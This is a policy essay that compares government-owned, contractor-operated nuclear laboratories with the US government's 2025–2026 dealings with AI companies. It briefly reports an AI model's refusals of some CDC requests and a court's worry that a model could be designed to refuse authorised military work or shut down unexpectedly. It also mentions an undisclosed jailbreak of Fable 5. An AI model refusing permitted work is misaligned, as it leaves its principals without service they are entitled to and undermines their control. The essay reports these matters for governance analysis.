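In March 1999 the *New York Times* reported that Los Alamos had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, who wrote computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. The newspaper called him a prime suspect in an FBI investigation of alleged Chinese theft of nuclear secrets. The laboratory's director, John Browne, had known of the investigation for more than a year, but the FBI had forbidden him to move Lee to other work or tell anyone else at the university. The university's president therefore learned of the case about a day before the public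 did.

Lee spent 278 days in prison, many of them in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count of downloading classified information, and the judge said the government's conduct had embarrassed the entire nation. A presidential advisory board chaired by former senator Warren Rudman praised the laboratories' science, condemned their security and reserved its harshest criticism for the department. Congress then created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency inside the department, to run the weapons programme.

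The affair also showed how little direct power the department had over the laboratory's employees. Energy secretary Bill Richardson wanted Browne to fire several people, including Siegfried Hecker, the former director. He invited Browne to breakfast in Santa Fe, arrived with television crews and made the demand on camera, but Browne refused. The following month the department gave Los Alamos its highest rating for security.

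In June 2000 staff discovered that two hard drives with classified information had gone missing during a wildfire that closed the laboratory. The drives turned up behind a copying machine two weeks later. In 2002 employees were accused of misusing laboratory purchase cards. A team from the university found lax controls and more than 250 audit recommendations that managers had not acted on. It also learned that managers had just fired two employees who had been reporting irregularities to the department. Browne resigned, and 17 employees lost their jobs, lost their management posts or were reassigned.

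The sums turned out to be small compared with the laboratory's $120 million purchasing budget. Over twelve months, auditors checked 170,000 transactions and found $3,000 in fraudulent purchases and $320,000 in costs that the department might refuse to cover. In the most famous case, an employee had supposedly bought a Ford Mustang with her card. She had actually called what she thought was an equipment supplier, and a car salesman who then had her card number billed the laboratory $30,000. No money changed hands. The university could not investigate until the FBI had finished, and by then the story had spread.

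Linton Brooks, the senior nuclear security official, told the Regents that the department shared the blame and that the quality of the science had not suffered. But in April 2003 Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, one of the university's strongest supporters, backed competition for the contract, and Congress passed a law that year requiring it.

In 1992 the department planned to put the contracts out to bid, but the university's president said it would not compete, and the department dropped the idea. This time officials believed that others could do the job, and in 2005 the university decided to compete. Among its reasons, Pelfrey mentions its sense of public duty, the effort it had already invested and the embarrassment of seeming to have lost the laboratories.

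The university's position weakened further in 2004, when Browne's successor, the retired admiral George Nanos, halted nearly all work after two classified disks seemed to have vanished and a laser injured a student's eye. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. The department withheld about two-thirds of that year's fee, which had a maximum of roughly $8.7 million.

### The 2006 contract

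Officials wanted the next operator of Los Alamos to have a business partner, and they raised the fee to attract companies. The maximum fee rose to about $79 million a year, roughly nine times what the university could have earned, on a budget of about $2.2 billion. Part of the fee was fixed, but most depended on how officials graded the year's work. Good grades could also extend the contract from seven years to as many as twenty.

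In the two main bids, the University of Texas partnered with Lockheed Martin, and the University of California partnered with the engineering and construction company Bechtel and two smaller firms, BWX Technologies and Washington Group International. In a 2004 poll, University of California professors favored by three to one that the university keep managing the laboratories, but only about a quarter wanted it to share management with an industrial partner. The California team won in December 2005, and its new company, Los Alamos National Security (LANS), took over on 1 June 2006.

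In *An Introductory Guide to UC's Ties to LANS LLC and LLNS LLC*, Eklund and Oakley (2007) explained to University of California staff how LANS worked. NNSA required a separate company that did nothing but perform the contract. LANS had almost no assets, and no significant staff or expertise apart from the people already at the laboratory, so NNSA had chosen it entirely for its owners' skills and promises.

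The university and Bechtel each appointed three of the six voting members of LANS's board, although one of Bechtel's seats went to a representative of the smaller firms. The university's chairman could break most ties. The university nominated the laboratory's director and Bechtel the deputy. Outside governors could advise but had no vote. Calling LANS a for-profit operator is therefore only partly accurate, since a public university held half the votes and nominated the director.

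The same four owners won the contract to run Livermore the following year through a second company, so the two rival design teams still shared the same owners, as they had under the university.

About 18,000 people at the two laboratories stopped being university employees and joined the new companies, where they did much the same work. They had to decide how to carry over their pensions. The new director of Los Alamos, Michael Anastasio, had been director of Livermore.

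The change raised the laboratory's costs because LANS received a larger fee and had to pay a New Mexico sales tax that the university had not owed. In September 2007 Anastasio warned that the next year's budget might fall $350 million short and that as many as 2,500 people could lose their jobs. The fee and the tax may have accounted for about half of the gap, and cuts in federal funding were a separate problem. The laboratory reduced its staff mainly through voluntary departures, and far fewer people left than he had feared.

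### The burst drum

The Department of Energy buries waste from nuclear weapons work at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, in a salt formation near Carlsbad, New Mexico. On 14 February 2014 a drum from Los Alamos burst there and released radioactive material. About twenty workers took in small amounts, and a little escaped above ground. The site did not accept waste again for about three years.

The drum held nitrate salts left over from plutonium processing. Packers at Los Alamos had mixed the salts with cat litter to soak up liquid, but the litter was made from wheat instead of clay. Nitrates help other substances burn, and wheat can burn, so the mixture heated up until the drum failed. Someone had written the wrong type of absorbent into the packing procedure, and nobody who knew enough chemistry caught the error. The laboratory was also trying to meet a June 2014 deadline, agreed with the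 state, for moving the waste off its land.

The director had already stopped most work in LANS's plutonium building in June 2013 because of weaknesses in the precautions against an accidental chain reaction. For the 2014 fiscal year, the department paid LANS about $6 million of a possible $63 million and took back a contract extension the company had earned. In December 2015, officials told LANS that they would put the contract out to bid.

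The penalty was large compared with the fee but small compared with the damage. Repairing and reopening the underground site cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars, and the department agreed to fund more than $70 million of projects in New Mexico to settle the state's penalties. An operator can lose its fee over an accident, but it does not pay for the accident itself, because the government still covers the costs of the work and indemnifies its nuclear contractors.

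### Two more reviews of mistrust

Mistrust between officials and the laboratories persisted after the change of operator. In 2012 a National Research Council committee found that the relationship between NNSA and its laboratories was broken badly enough to harm the laboratories' science. Many employees blamed the new companies for the extra paperwork, but the committee thought most of it came from elsewhere. It heard similar complaints at Sandia, whose operator had not changed.

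Congress set up another panel, led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's nuclear forces. In late 2014 the panel concluded that NNSA had failed as an experiment in governing the weapons programme. Congress had wanted to separate the programme from the department's bureaucracy, but ended up with two overlapping headquarters and no clear authority. The panel also found that the partnership between officials and operators had become an arm's-length and sometimes hostile relationship.

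The panel blamed the performance fee for part of this. Officials and operators spent time arguing over grades, and managers had reason to focus on whatever earned the most money that year. Augustine and Mies recommended a fixed fee that reflected the operator's real risks, and longer contracts for operators that did well. This was close to the arrangement the department had abandoned in 1992. Both men knew the operators' side well, since Augustine's company had run Sandia and Mies had sat on the LANS board as an outside governor.

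Gallo credits the 2015 congressional commission on the energy laboratories with the rule that the government decides what work is done and the contractor decides how. The commission counted more than fifty earlier reviews over four decades, many of which had made the same recommendations. It found much more trust at the laboratories under the Department of Energy's Office of Science than at the weapons laboratories. Both groups have the same general kind of contract, so the difference probably has more to do with the officials, the secrecy and the danger of the work than with the contract.

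The next Los Alamos contract offered a smaller maximum fee. In June 2018 NNSA awarded it to Triad National Security, a company formed by Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California, all of them non-profit or public bodies. Triad took over on 1 November 2018, with Thomas Mason, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as the laboratory's director. The University of California has been part of every operator since 1943, though it lost sole control in 2006 and belonged to the company that lost the contract in 2018.

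### Contractors at Aldermaston and Burghfield

AWE's main sites are at Aldermaston and Burghfield, west of London. The government ran them itself until 1993, when it hired Hunting-BRAE, a group of engineering and nuclear companies, to operate them. After a competition in 1999, it awarded a 25-year contract to AWE Management Ltd, according to a statement to Parliament by the defence secretary, Wallace (2020).

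AWE Management was a holding company. Its subsidiary, AWE plc, employed the staff and ran the sites, which the Ministry of Defence owned. The Nuclear Information Service's *AWE renationalisation "is not a magic bullet"* traces the changes in AWE Management's ownership. Lockheed Martin, the British services company Serco and British Nuclear Fuels had equal shares at first, and the American engineering company Jacobs bought British Nuclear Fuels' share in 2008. In 2016, after concerns about the consortium's performance, Lockheed Martin raised its stake to 51 percent, and Serco and Jacobs fell to 24.5 percent each. This made a single American company the majority owner of the contractor responsible for Britain's warheads.

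The ministry renegotiated the contract in the same year to gain more control over costs. By then it had a serious problem with MENSA, a new building at Burghfield for assembling and dismantling warheads. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing infrastructure projects on nuclear-regulated sites* (2020), the forecast cost had risen from £734 million in 2011 to £1.8 billion, and the building was more than six years late.

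AWE failed to supervise its subcontractors, and the ministry failed to supervise AWE. The ministry also started construction before the design was ready, which added nearly £400 million to the cost. The ministry paid all the extra cost because most of the subcontractors were paid their costs plus a margin and the main contract did not make AWE share the risk. When the ministry postponed work, partly to save money within a financial year, AWE earned additional fees.

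Nuclear regulation also weakened the incentive to save. AWE held the site licence and had to satisfy an independent regulator that could stop construction, while the ministry paid for the building. An operator in that position has good reason to choose a design the regulator will certainly accept and little reason to make it cheaper. Everyone involved admitted to some "gold-plating", according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Defence Nuclear Infrastructure* (2020).

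The committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, concluded more broadly that the risks of nuclear work are too large for a private company to carry, so the state bears them whoever owns or runs the site. It told the ministry to stop signing contracts that claimed to transfer risk when the transfer was "illusory". DuPont's lawyers had understood in 1942 that the state would bear the risks, and they made the government put that in writing.

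### The return to government ownership

On 1 July 2019 the ministry used a clause in the contract that allowed it to consider other ways of running AWE. On 2 November 2020 Wallace announced that the ministry would take over AWE plc. The contract was due to run until 2025, but the ministry could end it early without proving that the consortium had done anything wrong.

The ministry's most senior civil servant gave the official reasons in a letter to the committee in December (Lovegrove, 2020). He wrote that the consortium had brought stability, but that direct ownership would simplify the relationship, make the ministry more agile in managing the warhead programme and give it more direct control of the risks. He also described the old contract as a way of transferring risk to industry, although the ministry had accepted months earlier that failures and overruns would always fall on the state.

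Lovegrove did not criticise the consortium, but *No Go for GOCO*, a commentary by two analysts at the defence think tank RUSI, treated the decision as an admission that the model had failed. Officials and staff had complained about the model for years. AWE plc had paid a £1 million fine in 2018 over an electrical accident and was facing a second prosecution.

The timing suggests a further motive. In 2020 the government committed to building a replacement warhead. The ministry expected to invest billions of pounds at AWE over many years, and it probably wanted fewer companies between itself and the work.

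RUSI doubted that the ministry could do much better. The ministry had lost so much nuclear expertise that it relied on AWE employees on loan to fill specialist posts. Ministers had also repeatedly delayed deciding whether to build a new warhead, which left the requirements for new buildings uncertain. A change of owner would not fix either problem, though it would make AWE subject to Britain's freedom of information law.

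The transfer took effect on 1 July 2021. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AWE plc transferred to the MOD* (2021), AWE plc became a non-departmental public body, which the government owns but which has its own board and legal identity. AWE plc still employs the staff, holds the nuclear licences and runs the sites under a contract with the ministry, as described in AWE's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2023). The staff did not become civil servants. AWE's accountants still call the arrangement a management and operations contract.

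The financial terms changed more. AWE plc earned a fee of £2.3 million on its contracts in the nine months after the transfer. Its revenue for the 15-month accounting period that included those months was £1.4 billion. It also had to give the ministry £21.5 million of research tax credits. Under the old contract, the company kept such credits. The chief executive now answers to the ministry's Chief of Defence Nuclear, according to AWE. AWE's leaders reported a closer and more trusting relationship with the government, but they may have been reluctant to criticize their new owner.

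Public ownership did not fix AWE's record-keeping. In November 2025, four years after the Ministry of Defence took over AWE, Dunton (2025) reported in *MoD's accounts qualified over capital project concerns and liability figures* that the head of the National Audit Office would not fully endorse the ministry's accounts. The National Audit Office's *Spending watchdog issues qualified opinions on Ministry of Defence accounts* gives part of the reason. The ministry valued AWE's unfinished building projects at £6.13 billion, including £1.5 billion for older projects. The £1.5 billion figure had not changed for several years, and officials could not produce evidence to support it.

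### What a new operator changes

| | Los Alamos, 2006 | Los Alamos, 2018 | AWE, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the operator | The university, then the university with three companies | Then Battelle, Texas A&M and the university | The consortium, then the ministry |
| Legal employer | The university, then LANS | LANS, then Triad | AWE plc throughout |
| Top managers | New director | New director | Same chief executive, new board |
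| Fee | Maximum rose about ninefold | Maximum fell | Consortium's fee ended, small fee to AWE plc |
| Most of the staff | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |
| Owner of the site | Department of Energy | Department of Energy | Ministry of Defence |

Even top managers sometimes stay when the operator changes. Defense Daily reported that AWE's chief executive, Alison Atkinson, would sit on the new board, as would Gary Butler, who had served on the consortium's board. The ministry needed people who knew the warhead programme, and nearly all of them already worked at AWE.

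The replacements also changed little about who controlled the weapons. Elected governments still decided how many warheads to keep and whether to build new ones, and only they could decide to use them. Scientists at the laboratories still chose most of the technical methods. The director of Los Alamos remained responsible for the annual assessment of the weapons, and under both LANS and Triad the director was also the company's chief executive.

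Operators could slow the work more easily than they could redirect it. In 2013 the Los Alamos director stopped work with plutonium because he thought the precautions were too weak, and the government had to wait. In Britain the independent regulator could also halt construction. NNSA's laboratories have no equivalent regulator for nuclear safety, because the Department of Energy regulates its own sites and an outside safety board can only recommend changes. The managers and the regulator had these powers whether or not the operator made a profit.

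### How credible is the threat of replacement?

Governments have replaced the operator four times at these two laboratories, counting AWE Management's takeover from Hunting-BRAE, so operators have to take the threat of removal seriously. But replacement has been slow. More than three years passed between Domenici's call for competition and the arrival of LANS. After the drum burst, LANS ran the laboratory for another four years and nine months. Britain took two years from the first formal step, including 16 months to settle on a new arrangement. AI changes quickly, so if a government needed two to five years to remove an operator, the important decisions could be made in the meantime.

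Governments also have few organisations to choose from. Lockheed Martin lost the competition for Los Alamos in 2005 while it was running Sandia and helping to run AWE. Bechtel and BWX Technologies lost Los Alamos in 2018 but kept their shares in the company that runs Livermore. A company that expects to keep other contracts has less to fear from losing one. Britain had even fewer choices, and the Public Accounts Committee noted that four contractors held 97 percent of the nuclear programme's contracts by value.

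The threat of losing the contract mainly affects senior managers. Scientists and technicians expect to keep their jobs under a new employer, as the staff did at both laboratories, so they would suffer little if a bad decision lost the contract. The threat can make managers pay more attention to security, purchasing and safety, where officials can see mistakes. Officials would struggle to use it against bad technical advice, since they would need another expert to identify it. In 2003 the university lost its protected position over business failures that auditors could count, while its science, by Brooks's account, was as good as ever.

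The operators could be replaced only because the government owned the sites, the equipment and the weapons designs, and because the staff were willing to transfer. An AI company that owned its computers, code and model weights would be much harder to replace, and its researchers might prefer to stay with it. A government could buy those assets or insist on owning them from the start, as the Army did at Hanford.

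Operators have leverage too, because they can threaten to leave. The University of California did so successfully in 1992, when the department had no obvious substitute. By 2005 two large teams were bidding for Los Alamos, and the university was part of one of them.

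## What already ties AI companies to the US government

Government ownership made it possible to replace the operators at Los Alamos and AWE, but the US government owns very little of what AI companies use to make their models. The companies raise the money, build or rent the data centres, choose what to train and keep the weights. The government pays for access to finished models, much as it does for other software.

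The government's dealings with AI companies have grown quickly since 2025. The companies' models now run at the nuclear weapons laboratories and on the military's classified networks. In 2026 the government also clashed with Anthropic, first over how the military could use the company's Claude models and then over public access to a newer model.

### Leased computers and discounted models

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI systems. By May 2026 the department had made agreements with 24 companies, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). They included the chip makers NVIDIA and AMD, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

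Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said of the arrangement that the "government is not going to design the new biggest machines" and would not build them either. The wartime government owned the Hanford reactors, though it did not design them. AMD is helping to build two supercomputers, Lux and Discovery, at Oak Ridge, and the laboratory is leasing Lux instead of buying it. Gina Tourassi, who directs computing there, called this a "co-investment". The laboratory supplies the data, space, power and cooling, and its staff run the machine.

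Lux reverses the GOCO pattern, because it is private equipment on a government site that a government-sponsored laboratory operates. Tourassi expected it to be running by July 2026. Leasing helps because AI chips go out of date quickly and the laboratory did not need the full purchase price at the start. But when the lease ends, the government will keep the building and the power supply and may lose the computer.

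The government covers a GOCO operator's costs, whereas OpenAI is also subsidising government-funded researchers. In *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), OpenAI promised $4 million of access to its coding tool for about 2,000 Genesis researchers, and $3 million of model use for two large research projects. It also offered up to $10 million of model use for $2.5 million. If researchers used the full offer, they would receive about $14.5 million of free service at OpenAI's own prices.

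That is a small sum beside the $1.25 billion that Argonne alone spends in a year, and OpenAI benefits in return. More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories have already tested AI models on problems in their own fields and given structured feedback. Scientists who build their methods around a discounted tool may also find it hard to switch when the discount ends. OpenAI has promised selected laboratory leaders early access to some models so that they can prepare to use them.

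### Who owns the weights

OpenAI's models also run on a laboratory's own computer. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that scientists from Livermore and Sandia share, and it had done so by July 2026. A copy of the weights is therefore presumably on a machine that the government controls, but OpenAI did not announce that it would give up any rights in the model.

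Unlike DuPont at Hanford, OpenAI also kept a role in deciding how the laboratories would use the model for nuclear security. It promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances, but did not say whether those researchers could veto a use.

The laboratories also train models of their own, sometimes with companies. Fermilab's *Clause H.46* (2026), part of its operating contract since July, sets out rights in work done under a single Genesis Mission funding call. Its wording covers every national laboratory that wins money from that call, so other operators have probably accepted the same terms.

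Under the Energy Department's usual data rules, which apply to the laboratory's own work, the government owns the technical data and software that an operator first produces under its contract, though the operator can seek to claim copyright. Outside partners get better terms. In an open project, the government gets unlimited rights in all the data a partner delivers, so it can use the data for any purpose, publish them and let others use them. In a proprietary project, a partner can keep data from building a model confidential within the government and its contractors for up to five years, or longer with the department's permission. The government can use the data during that time and gets unlimited rights afterwards.

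Clause H.46, by contrast, lists weights as "AI artifacts", together with code, prompts and training data. It names no default owner of the weights, and leaves the partners in a proprietary project to divide the rights to all these artifacts in a separate agreement before work begins. The companies that made plutonium for the Atomic Energy Commission had no such rights to negotiate. But the clause defines data broadly enough that the government could probably claim a licence to any weights a partner delivered.

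The department set stricter rules for sharing with foreign organisations. A partner in a proprietary project needs the department's approval to share unpublished results with organisations controlled by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Belarus. For two years after the project ends, it needs approval to share them with any foreign-controlled organisation. Neither restriction applies to a free public licence. During those two years, a partner could therefore not privately license a model to a French company without approval, but could apparently release it to everyone under a free public licence.

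### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon's agreements are larger. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and warfighting, and these became the basis of AI tools on the military's classified networks. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept sued to obtain. The documents describe engineers working closely with the military on how to use the technology. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so even the full $200 million would have come to about a twelfth of Argonne's spending each year.

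Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do or enforce the limits by technical means.

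In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to negotiate over GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to AI models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be fatal, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He said that the military, not private companies, made military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

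Hegseth objected that a supplier was trying to gain a veto over military operations. In his view, the law already limited what the armed forces could do, and decisions within those limits belonged to the president and his appointees, not to "unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic had wanted a role in approving operations. He later said its leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

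Anthropic's two restrictions needed different kinds of justification. One depended on Claude's reliability. The Pentagon could test that for itself, and it already evaluated each new model before using it. The other depended on whether the law protects Americans well enough from AI surveillance. That is largely a political question, and a company that makes models has no special authority to answer it. But Anthropic was not asking to decide it for the Pentagon's several other suppliers.

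On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Groves had also pressed DuPont hard in 1942, but he relied on persuasion, and DuPont won nearly all the terms it wanted.

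Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on them. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws meant to keep sabotage and spying out of government systems. NNSA, which sponsors GOCO laboratories, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's model and sent the company stop-work orders.

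A GOCO operator that displeases its sponsor can lose a contract. Anthropic stood to lose its private customers as well, because many large companies also sell to the military. It said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, many times what the Pentagon contract was worth.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the two laws involved had to be challenged in different ones. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand and had gone beyond what the law allowed. She concluded that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". One of her reasons was that on 4 March, just after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and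 wrote that "we are very close here".

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

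Judge Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a model after delivery. By then the government had retreated from its claim about hidden access. Judge Katsas's concern about design applies before delivery, when the company controls everything about the model and could train it to refuse, without needing hidden access later.

A smaller incident gives that concern some support. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the refusals were malicious. The military used a different version. Lin also noted that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss such faults. But tests can easily miss a refusal that happens only in rare circumstances, and many such circumstances arise in combat.

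The government's conduct weakened its case in another way. In May it argued that Anthropic might withdraw its models at any time, while officials were working out how to use the company's most powerful model, Mythos, against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Officials could answer that losing a tool for finding software flaws would do less harm than losing one that troops rely on in battle. Lin wrote that the government had offered no evidence to explain the difference.

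Opinion on the rulings has divided along similar lines. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wrote that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

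On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the court would grant it, because the full court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's ban in the rest of the government, and it also blocks Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic. Neither court would require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

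The Pentagon began moving its classified work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of it had moved to other companies' models by 10 September and that the department expected to finish that month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the department's mistake had been to rely on a single model. Replacing Anthropic took about seven months, whereas the changes of operator at Los Alamos and AWE took two to nearly five years. The Pentagon had competing products to choose from and no staff or sites to transfer. But changing suppliers gave it no control over what Anthropic or any other company would build next.

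### Fable 5 and the June order

The government had almost no formal power over when companies released their models. In late May 2026 the White House withdrew a draft executive order on the subject, and in June Trump signed a slightly different version, Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the government asks companies to let it examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. Officials use a classified standard to test how well the models can carry out cyberattacks. Companies take part voluntarily and do not need a licence to release a model.

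The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. It proposes that FFRDCs such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, because they take no money from AI developers. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, although the extra check would take time. They would be much less independent of the government than of the companies, since several already work for the agencies that would set the standard.

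Around the same time, the government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The fullest account is *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an opinion article in The Cairo Review that relies on public reports and Anthropic's statement. The government believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or bypass its safeguards, but according to the article it gave Anthropic no evidence or details. Amazon Web Services had reportedly warned officials about the problem. Anthropic said the weakness was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

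Much of the evidence is still classified or disputed. Officials may have had good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, since publishing it would help attackers, but as a result outsiders cannot judge whether the restriction was necessary. It is also unclear which agency had the authority to impose it. The Cairo Review describes intelligence agencies, the White House, a cloud provider and the company improvising the decision together.

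Congress could cancel the Superconducting Super Collider because it was funding the project, whereas Fable 5 was a finished commercial product that the government had neither ordered nor funded. If officials can restrict such a product without a clear procedure, they may have more influence in practice than the order gives them. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access and regular consultation before major releases, even though the order is voluntary.

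### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would presumably apply.

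The Accord has no equivalent of the Energy Department's site offices. Each company hires its own auditor, which gives officials a new source of information but will depend on the company for its contract. The Accord is voluntary, so it gives the government no legal power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. It also leaves ownership with the companies, although Trump has raised the idea of public stakes in them.

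### GOCO features in AI, December 2026

| GOCO feature | In AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The government owns the site and equipment | Companies own or rent most data centres, and Oak Ridge leases Lux | Absent, and reversed at Oak Ridge |
| The government owns the product | Companies keep their weights, and partners in proprietary Genesis projects negotiate theirs | Mostly absent |
| The government holds the data | Laboratories and the military keep their own data, and companies keep their training data | Partly present |
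| The government pays the costs | Agencies buy access, and OpenAI subsidises some researchers | Absent, and sometimes reversed |
| The sponsor decides the use | The Pentagon demands all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused two | Disputed |
| The sponsor can stop the work | Pre-release access is voluntary, but officials restricted Fable 5 | Unclear |
| The government can replace the operator | The Pentagon changed suppliers in months but cannot direct what companies build | Present for finished models only |
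| The work stays separate from the operator's other business | Companies sell closely related models to the public | Absent |

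## Proposals for a state-directed AGI project

The US government buys AI models, tests some of them and has restricted access to a few, but it has not directed a company to build AGI and hand over the result. Since 2024, several people have argued that it should or will do so. Most of them expect researchers now at AI companies to do the work. They disagree about who would employ those researchers, who would pay and who could stop the project.

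### A merger of contractors

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government AGI project in June 2024. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that one would exist in some form by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government might deal with AI companies as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them and the large cloud providers. He expected the companies to merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress to pay for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

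Aschenbrenner gave three main reasons for a state-directed project. He thought no private company could protect a model's weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. He didn't want one chief executive or a non-profit board to command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. And he expected competing companies to race when they ought to slow down. A single project could delay a training run by three months if its safety measurements looked ambiguous, whereas a company that waited might lose its lead. He admitted he was not confident the government would handle such choices well.

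The comparison with Boeing implies an arrangement very different from Hanford's. The Pentagon says what it wants from a bomber, but the company designs it and can use what it learns in other products. Aschenbrenner counted this as an advantage, since Boeing developed the B-47 and B-52 with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He expected AI companies to sell civilian products once the dangerous early period had passed. He also noted that private companies may never possess a complete nuclear weapon, and called his own plan "unprecedentedly privatized" by that standard. A contractor that trained a model would have the weights, at least for a time, whereas DuPont had no plutonium left after it made a delivery.

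In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commission thus set the program's goal and much of its pace in advance. The wartime Manhattan Project also began as a race, against Germany, and it kept to its July 1945 deadline after Germany had surrendered.

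### A secured project under the Energy Department

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) contains the most detailed plan. Over a year, Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the company Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces veterans and researchers at AI companies. Harris and Harris were mainly worried about spying and sabotage. One former operator told them that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a key part of a data centre, and the head of security at a $2 billion site said that repairs would take at least six months. Teams studying whether an existing data centre could be made secure enough had provisionally concluded that it could not. Harris and Harris therefore proposed building a new one far from cities and running secret operations to delay China's work.

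Under one proposal, if a single department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which knows about supercomputers, infrastructure and security. The department already has authority to sign management and operating contracts, which would remove a legal obstacle. Most of the specialists consulted, including some officials, doubted that the government could run such fast-moving work day to day. Officials would therefore supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, the control of the AI systems and the chain of command, while the companies handled the technical work.

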